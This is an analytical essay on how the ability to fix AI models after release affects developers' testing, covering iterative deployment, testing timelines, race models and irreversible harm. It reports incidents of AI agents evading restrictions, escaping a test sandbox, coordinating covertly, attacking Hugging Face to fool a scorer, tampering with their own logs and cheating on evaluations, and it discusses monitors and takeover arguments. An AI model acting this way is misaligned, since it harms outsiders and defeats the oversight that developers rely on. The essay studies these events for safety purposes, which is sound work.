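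OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it. When OpenAI recreated a few of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

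This is useful evidence that a developer can learn from a model in use, but OpenAI was judging itself. It chose which incidents to describe, decided which failures were minor and didn't publish how many there were. Several weeks is also a short time to go without a serious incident when few people are using the model, as the 1% release shows.

Tests that gave the model more time might have revealed the problem before anyone used the model for everyday work. At least one of the incidents happened during an internal test, and the model needed about an hour to get round the restriction. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured this behaviour, and the company now says that tests should run for as long as real tasks do.

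OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But nobody outside the company had access to the model, so the episode supports limited, monitored use much more than wide release. OpenAI could pause quickly because no customers relied on the model, and it had fewer sessions to monitor. Even this limited use had effects outside the company. The model once posted its work on a public website against instructions, and other people had seen and used the idea before OpenAI withdrew it. The idea was a harmless improvement in training small models, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back confidential information.

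### GPT-2 and the purpose of going slowly

People who favour iterative deployment can disagree about how cautious it should be. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. The company later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

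In its 2025 statement, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that GPT-2's release had been iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He worried that the company was now placing the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait, and would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

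Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make, but the sequence of events supports him. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because a precaution against a 5% chance of disaster will look unnecessary 19 times out of 20. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, points out that critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, before anyone knew what people would do with it. By waiting, the company could check whether its fears were justified while it could still withhold the full model.

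Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop. He would also let them move faster with hosted models than with open-weight ones, because a provider has more options if something goes wrong. A developer that took his condition seriously would decide before each stage what result would make it pause or turn back. If no result could change its plans, it would learn little that affected safety by releasing the model gradually.

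### When the next model is very different

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes between them. Facebook updated its website this way, but a new AI model may answer almost every question differently from the old one. Trager wasn't convinced by OpenAI's assumption that successive systems would have similar effects.

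Mowshowitz thinks several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, may already have been jumps of this kind. He worries most about a future model capable enough to defeat existing safety methods, because the same abilities would make its failures more dangerous. Years of experience with weaker models could then make developers overconfident.

OpenAI could reply that holding models back makes the jumps between releases larger. If a company keeps improving a model in private for two years, the public sees two years of progress at once. A company could also give a very different model to 100 people before 10,000. This would limit the damage from an unexpected failure, but it wouldn't make lessons from the previous model more reliable.

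However, releasing models sooner may not give society more time to adapt. Mowshowitz argues that releasing ChatGPT mainly caused a huge increase in AI use, interest and spending. If that spending brought the next models sooner, schools had longer to get used to the first chatbot but less time to prepare for its successors.

### What use doesn't reveal

Users can help find defects, as they did with Firefox's crash reports, but many failures of AI models are harder to notice than a crash. Someone who gets the right answer from a model that falsely reports having searched the web has little reason to complain. If an AI payroll assistant wrongly tells an employee that she isn't owed any overtime, she may believe it and not report the error.

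Developers can look for problems that users don't report. OpenAI has AI models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then examine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations with these signs are about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for how models should behave. This method helps when a user is annoyed but doesn't say why, but it won't find the employee who was grateful for a wrong answer or a user who enjoyed being flattered into a bad decision.

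Slow harms are difficult to find for a different reason. Suppose trainee bookkeepers who rely on the assistant gradually lose the ability to spot errors, and the effect takes a year to show. If the company releases a new version every ten weeks, five more will be out by then, and it will be hard to tell which versions contributed. Testing for another two months before release wouldn't have found the problem either. The company could learn more by giving the assistant to only half of its customers at first and comparing their trainees with those of the other half. But the other half would have to wait a year, and many might buy a competitor's assistant instead.

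Even when use reveals a problem, the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit from the discovery. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". Short raised a similar objection to Wildavsky, who added up benefits and harms across society but said little about who received them. Waiting also deprives people of a model that would have benefited them. But the employees whose wages a bookkeeper calculates with an unfinished assistant haven't accepted any risk, even if she accepted some by volunteering to try it.

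## Have AI developers tested less because they can fix models later?

A developer might cut its testing because it can repair a model later, or because a rival is about to release one. To show that the ability to make repairs later caused the cut, an investigator would need evidence that testing time or effort fell, that the developer was counting on later fixes, and that it wouldn't have cut as much just to keep up with competitors.

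In the release-timing model, cheaper repair and competition both shorten the best testing time. That time depends on the ratio of *k*, the cost of a residual defect, to *c*, the cost of a week of testing and delay. Cheaper fixes lower *k*, while competition raises *c* because a company that waits a week may lose customers for good. In the payroll example, multiplying *c* by five shortens the best testing time exactly as much as dividing *k* by five.

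| | Weeks of testing | Residual defects | Cost of those defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive fixes, weak competition | 23.0 | 10 | $0.5m |
| Cheap fixes, weak competition | 6.9 | 50 | $0.5m |
| Expensive fixes, strong competition | 6.9 | 50 | $2.5m |
| Cheap fixes, strong competition | 0 | 100 | $1.0m |

Cheap fixes or strong competition alone would shorten the company's testing to about seven weeks, so the length of testing isn't enough to tell which one was responsible. The harm after release would be better evidence, because it is five times as large under competition as under cheap fixes, but AI developers don't publish a figure like that. With both changes, the company doesn't test at all, so neither change alone accounts for the loss of those last seven weeks.

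### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the claim to eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, and adds that some of GPT-4's worrying abilities came to light only after two months. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

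OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety framework.

The point about automation is reasonable. If the payroll company's testers found defects twice as fast, they would get from 100 defects to 10 in 11.5 weeks instead of 23, and nobody would be worse off. But automation doesn't address another complaint that The Decoder describes. OpenAI had committed to misuse tests in which experts train a model further on dangerous material to see how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. The *Financial Times* found that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models.

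In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected public figures on how long outside testers had to test models before release. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, appears often in the list.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
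|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
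| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had more time with OpenAI's models in 2025 than in 2024. It had at least two weeks with o3, the model in the *Financial Times* story, so some testers evidently got much longer than others. Testing time for Anthropic's Claude models did fall, from eight days to three working days between two versions released about ten weeks apart. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of the later version because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long.

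The big drop in testing time seems to have come earlier. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before release, while outside testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before release. But nobody has published how long any one tester spent on either model, and GPT-4 may have been unusual. A European code of practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests of serious risks, and no entry in the table reaches that.

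In July 2026, some testers again reported having days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often had to share one connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit, so a week of access might allow much less than a week of testing. Developers also give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers "have to stay on their good side", which gives testers a reason not to insist on more time.

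Testing time is a crude measure of effort. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Another week of the same tests would hardly have settled which estimate was right. But OpenAI had also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and had told it about incidents inside the company. METR found this more informative about some dangers than a traditional test before release could be.

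Outside testers have therefore probably had less time per model since GPT-4, but it's unclear whether that time has kept falling. None of these figures include testing by the developers' own staff, who do most of it.

### What OpenAI left until after release

The people who complained to the *Financial Times* about shorter tests blamed OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Any evidence that the ability to fix models later played a part must come mainly from OpenAI's own documents.

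OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the safety report for an earlier model, attributes the company's continual changes to its models to a "commitment to iterative deployment" and warns that the version in use may perform differently from the versions tested. This shows that OpenAI expected to keep changing the model after release, but not that it tested the model less for that reason.

OpenAI's safety framework is better evidence. The company revised it in the same month as the *Financial Times* story. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and planned to deal with it through its terms of use and by watching for misuse after release. For at least this one kind of harm, OpenAI replaced testing before release with control afterward. But the new framework also made competition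 a reason for doing less, because it allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described in detail its decision to release an April 2025 update that caused GPT-4o to flatter ChatGPT's users. Before release, the update passed automated tests of its abilities, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experts at the company also tried talking to it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, worrying mostly about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of excessive flattery for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

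OpenAI then had to weigh the good scores against the experts' vague doubts. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and by about Tuesday it had restored the old version, so users had the update for up to five days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update flattered users and could also feed their anger or encourage them to act on impulse.

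OpenAI doesn't say whether the prospect of an easy reversal influenced its decision, but it could have done so without anybody mentioning it. Suppose holding back an update costs $1 million, and a bad update does $2 million of harm a day. If the company can reverse it in five days, a bad update costs $10 million, and releasing the update makes sense if the chance that it is bad is below 10%. If a reversal takes 50 days, the chance has to be below 1%. A few experts' feeling that something is off might reasonably suggest a 5% chance. The company would then hold back the update if reversing it took 50 days, but release it if reversing it took five.

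However, OpenAI's stated reason, that it trusted the scores and the users' reactions more than the experts' impressions, would explain the decision by itself. OpenAI might have done the same with a product it couldn't recall.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, since it hadn't tested for flattery. But another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. OpenAI lacked a test for flattery and a rule that let experts' doubts stop a release.

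OpenAI has since promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when nobody can measure them precisely and the other scores look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and stop treating any release as small. It had considered this update too subtle to announce.

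OpenAI tests extensively before release for the gravest dangers it knows of, but still expects to find subtle problems partly through use. That is sensible if the subtle problems do little harm before OpenAI fixes them. In this case, the actual harm *H* may have exceeded OpenAI's forecast *E*, because the company hadn't fully realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This looks more like misjudgement than moral hazard, although the account comes from OpenAI itself.

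### When rivals spend safety on speed

When developers compete, a better safeguard can lead them to take more risk. Robert Trager, who doubted that lessons from one AI model carry over to the next, modeled this effect with Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces their model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every developer about it, yet a few years later the systems in use are as dangerous as before.

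Suppose two developers each accept a 4% risk of disaster, and a discovery would cut that risk to 2% if they kept building the same systems. Each could instead build a more capable system and return to 4%. If either holds back, the other is likely to win the market, so both build the more capable system, which offsets 100% of the reduction in risk.

This doesn't happen in the model when both developers are already building the most capable systems they can. They can't turn extra safety into extra capability, so the risk falls to 2%. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when developers are already reckless. Quick repair also improves safety, so developers could turn it into extra capability too, though the model wasn't built to study repair.

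Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show why more spending on safety might not keep up. In their model, each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance, and more capable systems are harder to make safe. If a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ),

where α measures how quickly computing power improves safety, β how quickly it improves performance, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the odds start at 9 to 1. If θ is 0.5, they improve to about 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to about 7.6 to 1, even though the developer has doubled its spending on safety. So even a developer that tests more than it used to could be releasing riskier models.

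In a third model, repair and competition interact. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a race in which a developer that skips precautions works faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Suppose it works 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning is very large. Developers who could decide together would skip precautions only if the risk of disaster were below 33%, since working 1.5 times as fast with a 67% chance of avoiding disaster only breaks even. Competing developers skip them at any risk below 78%, because a careful developer that loses the race gets none of the prize.

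Now suppose that better repair lowers the risk of disaster without precautions from 85% to 60%. The competitors, who avoided the danger by taking precautions at 85%, now skip them, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%. Developers who decided together would still take precautions at 60%, so the carelessness requires both competition and better repair. These percentages come from a very simple model and aren't estimates for AI companies.

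### An experiment with an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who won or tied could still suffer a setback, and the risk grew with their share of unsafe choices. For players who always chose unsafe development, it reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

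By the thresholds in the earlier model, players should have been careful at 90% but not at 60%. In their main planned comparison, the researchers found no difference between those two groups. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the other player had just made one. When both had just played safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. But that result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly the other way. The paper's title therefore claims more than the evidence supports.

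The experiment also can't show that competition makes people careless, because it had no comparison group of people playing alone. Players couldn't repair anything, so the closest equivalent to better repair was a lower maximum risk. Cutting it from 90% to 60% had no detectable effect. Players in the 10% group seemed somewhat more willing to take risks, but after the first round this difference wasn't statistically significant. If AI developers behaved like these players, they would respond more to what a rival had just done than to the consequences of their own mistakes. But companies have more at stake than the players did, and more time to think.

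### The pauses of 2026

Developers sometimes stop while their rivals continue. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and security, after its AI agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said the changes came at "great cost", though it kept working on products for customers.

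OpenAI had also delayed some work on Astra, its next major model, because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model for that reason. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described a new test that such models must pass before the company's own staff may use them, but didn't say how long the testing had taken.

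These delays show that developers sometimes slow down despite competition. They are weaker evidence against the idea that easy repair makes developers less careful, because the danger arose during training, and a later patch to a released model couldn't have prevented it. A developer that relied heavily on fixing its products after release might still take great care at a stage where those fixes wouldn't help. OpenAI also paused its training only after an attack.

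In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That argument is about competition, and it would apply equally to models that nobody could repair.

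### A model that OpenAI couldn't take back

The closest thing to a fair test is an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* explains that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were out, so it couldn't fix this model so easily after release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the release twice within four weeks, the second time because the company wanted to run more safety tests and look more closely at high-risk areas. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K2 model in the week of the second delay.

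OpenAI took extra time over a model it couldn't recall, even while a rival was releasing one. This resembles Facebook's heavier testing of its phone apps, and it is what we would expect if companies normally test less when they can easily fix a product later. Competition alone doesn't explain the extra time, since OpenAI had the same rivals whichever kind of model it released.

The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI earns most of its money from models on its own servers, so delaying a free one probably lost it less revenue than delaying one of those would have. An open-weight model would also need more testing even if it could be recalled, because users can retrain it to remove the safeguards. And a company that is late has good reason to say it is being careful, even if the delay has another cause.

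A better study would compare the hours one developer spent testing hosted and open-weight models of similar ability, both when a rival was about to release something and when none was. It should also cover periods with different numbers of competitors, because *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, another theoretical paper, predicts that an industry with more firms will put more of its resources into speed and less into safety. If developers tested hosted models less than open-weight ones even when no rival was close to a release, the ability to fix models later would be reducing testing by itself. A gap that appeared only when a rival was close would mean that this ability matters mainly by making rushing less risky.

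The second possibility seems more likely on present evidence. Testers and developers mostly say that testing is rushed because of competition, while OpenAI's framework and its open-weight delay suggest that the company takes more care over what it can't control after release. But no one outside the companies can yet say how many days of testing developers have skipped because they can easily fix models later.

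## What if the harm cannot be undone?

A provider can withdraw a hosted AI model in minutes, but not the answers it has already given. Suppose a chatbot explains to somebody how to make a dangerous virus. The provider may block such questions within an hour, but the person who asked still has the answer and can pass it on. No one can recall leaked data or downloaded copies of an open-weight model either.

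A company can sometimes undo harm more easily than it can fix the product that caused it. If a shop's tills overcharge by ten cents and can't receive updates, replacing them may take months, but the shop can refund its customers in the meantime. A developer therefore has to judge separately how quickly it can change its product and how much of the harm it could undo.

### One defect in a hundred

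In the payroll example, an ordinary residual defect costs $50,000. If one defect in a hundred also did $100 million of harm that nobody could undo, the average cost of a residual defect would rise by $1 million. With the other figures unchanged, *k* would rise to $1.05 million and the best testing time would rise from 23.0 weeks to 53.5.

When the harm is irreversible, cheaper fixes barely change the best testing time. If the ordinary cost falls to $10,000, *k* is still $1.01 million, and the best testing time falls by less than half a week, to 53.1 weeks. Without that harm, the same saving shortened it by 16 weeks.

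| With cheap fixes | 6.9 weeks of testing | 23.0 weeks | 53.1 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual defects | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Chance of irreversible harm | 39% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Testing, delay and ordinary defects | $0.85m | $1.25m | $2.66m |
| Expected irreversible harm | $50m | $10m | $0.5m |

A company that ignored the irreversible harm would cut its testing from 23.0 weeks to 6.9. This would save $0.4 million but add $40 million to the expected harm. Yet the company would have a 61% chance of seeing nothing go badly wrong, and might take that as proof that the shorter tests were enough.

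The company may not have $100 million to lose. If it is worth $20 million, an irreversible defect can't cost it more than that, so its own best choice is to test for 37.4 weeks and accept about a 2% chance of disaster. This is moral hazard even if the law holds the company liable for all the harm.

These figures assume that testers find the irreversible defects as easily as the others. If they found only 1% of the irreversible defects a week instead of 10%, the best testing time would be about 300 weeks, or nearly six years. Testing and delay would cost $15 million by then, and $5 million of expected harm would remain. If testing couldn't find these defects at all, the best testing time would return to 6.9 weeks, because more testing would catch only ordinary defects. The expected irreversible harm would be $100 million however long the company tested.

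If a program could cause irreversible harm, the company could keep it to itself or restrict who uses it. Restriction works well when the harm grows with the number of users, or when only a malicious user would cause it and the company can keep such people out. It works badly when any one user could cause the full harm by accident.

### Waiting for information

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has an extra value when an action is irreversible and better information is on its way. Economists call this extra value an option value. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of natural land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but if it builds now, it can't restore the valley after learning how much people valued it.

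Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and earning $10 million, and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible net loss of $50 million. Releasing it is worth $4 million on average, so a developer choosing only between releasing it now and never releasing it would release it. But suppose outside researchers will establish within six months whether the model is dangerous, and waiting would reduce the earnings from a safe model to $9 million. Waiting is then worth $8.1 million on average, because the developer can cancel the release if the model is dangerous.

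If the developer could undo a bad release for $1 million, releasing now would be worth $8.9 million and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the developer would learn nothing from it. But imperfect information can still justify waiting, which would be worth about $5.6 million even if the researchers would catch only half of all dangerous models.

But developers can learn some things only by releasing a model, which is the main argument for iterative deployment. If nobody can tell whether the model is dangerous until people use it, the developer learns nothing by waiting six months. It could instead try the model on 1% of its users for six months, but the value of the trial depends heavily on how the harm arises.

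| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$10m | −$50m | +$4.0m |
| Wait for the researchers | +$9m | no release | +$8.1m |
| Try it on 1% of users, with 1% of the harm | +$9m | −$0.5m | +$8.05m |
| Try it on 1% of users, with all the harm | +$9m | −$50m | +$3.1m |

A small trial is almost as good as waiting for the researchers when harm grows with the number of users. But if a single leak does all the harm, the trial is worse than an immediate release, because it delays the benefits without reducing the danger.

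Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies before a useful medical model is available has lost as much as a patient harmed by a faulty one. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, waiting may not prevent any harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Learning by testing a model can expose outsiders to harm even when the company runs the test internally, in isolation from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part, but without its usual safeguards.

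The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, which it was supposed to have no contact with |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
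| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI leads the company to connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed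 more than 17,000 recorded events.

No person had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

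OpenAI could lock away the experimental model, and Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords. But the agents had also copied some private data to a public page, where anybody could have downloaded it, so a later fix might not undo the harm. This happened even though no customer had ever used the model.

Longer testing before release would not have prevented this, because the tests themselves were the danger. The release-timing model leaves out the risk of accidents during testing. Suppose each week of testing carries a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm. That adds $100,000 to the expected cost of each week, and the best testing time falls from 53.1 weeks to 42.1. The chance of an accident during those 42.1 weeks would be about 4%, higher than the roughly 1.5% chance of irreversible harm after release. The company would gain much more by making its tests safer than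 by shortening them.

OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It later found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during this test. It also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company improved the system using what it learned from the attack.

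The repairs in early July look like what Rao and colleagues call a shallow fix. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found new ones. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on. It isn't clear that confidence in quick repair caused this, but a team that expected repairs to hold would have had less reason to keep testing paused.

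METR's investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove unpublished information. METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings is largely OpenAI's own.

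### Arguments that trial and error will fail

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The phrase suggests that a smaller failure will come before a much larger one and help people prevent it. Some writers on AI risk doubt that this will happen in the cases that matter most.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", because an AI system will eventually be capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, and nobody could then learn from the failure. Developers can experiment safely only on weaker systems, so what they learn has to carry over to much more capable ones. He expects it often won't, because some problems will appear only in systems clever enough to deceive their makers, and others may return after a first patch has suppressed them. He also argues that developers can't wait until they are certain, since he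 expects several others to be able to build an equally dangerous system within about two years.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines these premises separately. He accepts that nobody learns from extinction, but points out that this alone is little evidence of how likely extinction is. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might be poisoned. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where failure does less harm. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can practise well enough on weaker AI systems.

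Carlsmith also thinks people might avoid a critical try of the simplest kind by making sure no single AI system could take over the world. But they might need other AI systems to keep the strongest one in check, and those systems could then take over together. He suggests keeping AI systems from coordinating could be an important defence. The attack on Hugging Face makes that defence look harder, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

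John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if people can see problems and correct them, AI will probably turn out all right, so most of the danger lies in cases where they can't. A sudden jump in ability could leave no time for correction, or a system could behave well only to deceive its makers. But he puts more weight on ordinary reasons people miss problems.

Efforts to remove problems can hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. They stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently. He thinks training a model on people's reactions has the same effect, and gives the example of a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to grip the ball.

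People may also not know which dangers to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that the design works and publish it without asking whether the generator could be used as a bomb. And some harms, like those from leaded petrol, take decades to appear, so no short laboratory test would expose them.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that trial and error can partly work. The commenter argued that training on people's reactions fixes some problems and hides others, and that fixing those it can could be enough. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them.

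*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* replies by imagining an extremely careful team improving a fairly obedient AI step by step. It guesses that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the project 25% of the time, deception or hidden problems 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these dangers are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they tend to occur in the same projects, it could be as high as 30%. Even on this more hopeful account, the team would probably fail.

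According to *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), people have a poor record at long chains of reasoning that they can't check against experience. The alternative to trial and error, working out beforehand how to make AI safe, would depend on such reasoning. If the paper is right, doubts about trial and error are more a reason to limit what developers build and who can use it than a reason to trust theory.

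The attack on Hugging Face partly supports OpenAI's case for gradual progress. The agents' behaviour was alarming, but OpenAI could still shut them down and strengthen its safeguards. However, there had been warning signs since May, and the agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found successful, small-scale tampering in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but investigators relied on the same records, so they would have less to learn from if a more capable model tampered more skilfully.

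Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers who can't be sure of getting a model's goals right should prioritize building and testing safeguards to catch and correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong. This works only if they notice the problem while they can still stop the model. OpenAI stopped its agents in time to prevent anything worse, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

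## Which rules and practices keep developers careful when fixes are cheap?

The payroll company may test too little because its customers bear the losses from errors, because it counts on fixes that customers never install, because it overlooks harm that no fix can undo, or because it underestimates how often its program fails. A remedy for one of these problems may not solve another. For example, the threat of a lawsuit won't make the company test longer if it believes its program has hardly any errors. Each remedy also depends on someone having the right information.

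| What goes wrong | Possible remedies | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Other people bear the harm | Liability | Courts: who caused the harm and how large it was |
| Fixes don't reach users | Duties to supply and distribute updates | Regulators: when the maker learned of a flaw and what it did |
| Harm can't be undone | Required testing, approval before release, safety cases | Regulators: how likely the harm is before it has ever happened |
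| The company misjudges its own risk | Staged release, error budgets, outside evaluators | The company: how often its product really fails |

### Rules that a company sets for itself

A company that releases a new version in stages should decide beforehand which results will stop the release, because a manager who has already announced a launch date can usually find an innocent explanation for a few extra errors.

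Suppose a company's current payroll program gets one payslip in 1,000 wrong, and the company wants to stop any new version that gets two in 1,000 wrong. It could run the new version on 10,000 payslips and stop if 16 or more are wrong. A version as good as the old one would make about ten errors and have a 5% chance of being stopped, while a version twice as bad would have an 84% chance. With only 1,000 payslips, the company might stop at three or more errors. It would then stop a good version 8% of the time and a bad one only 32% of the time. So the rule has to set the size of each stage as well as the number of errors.

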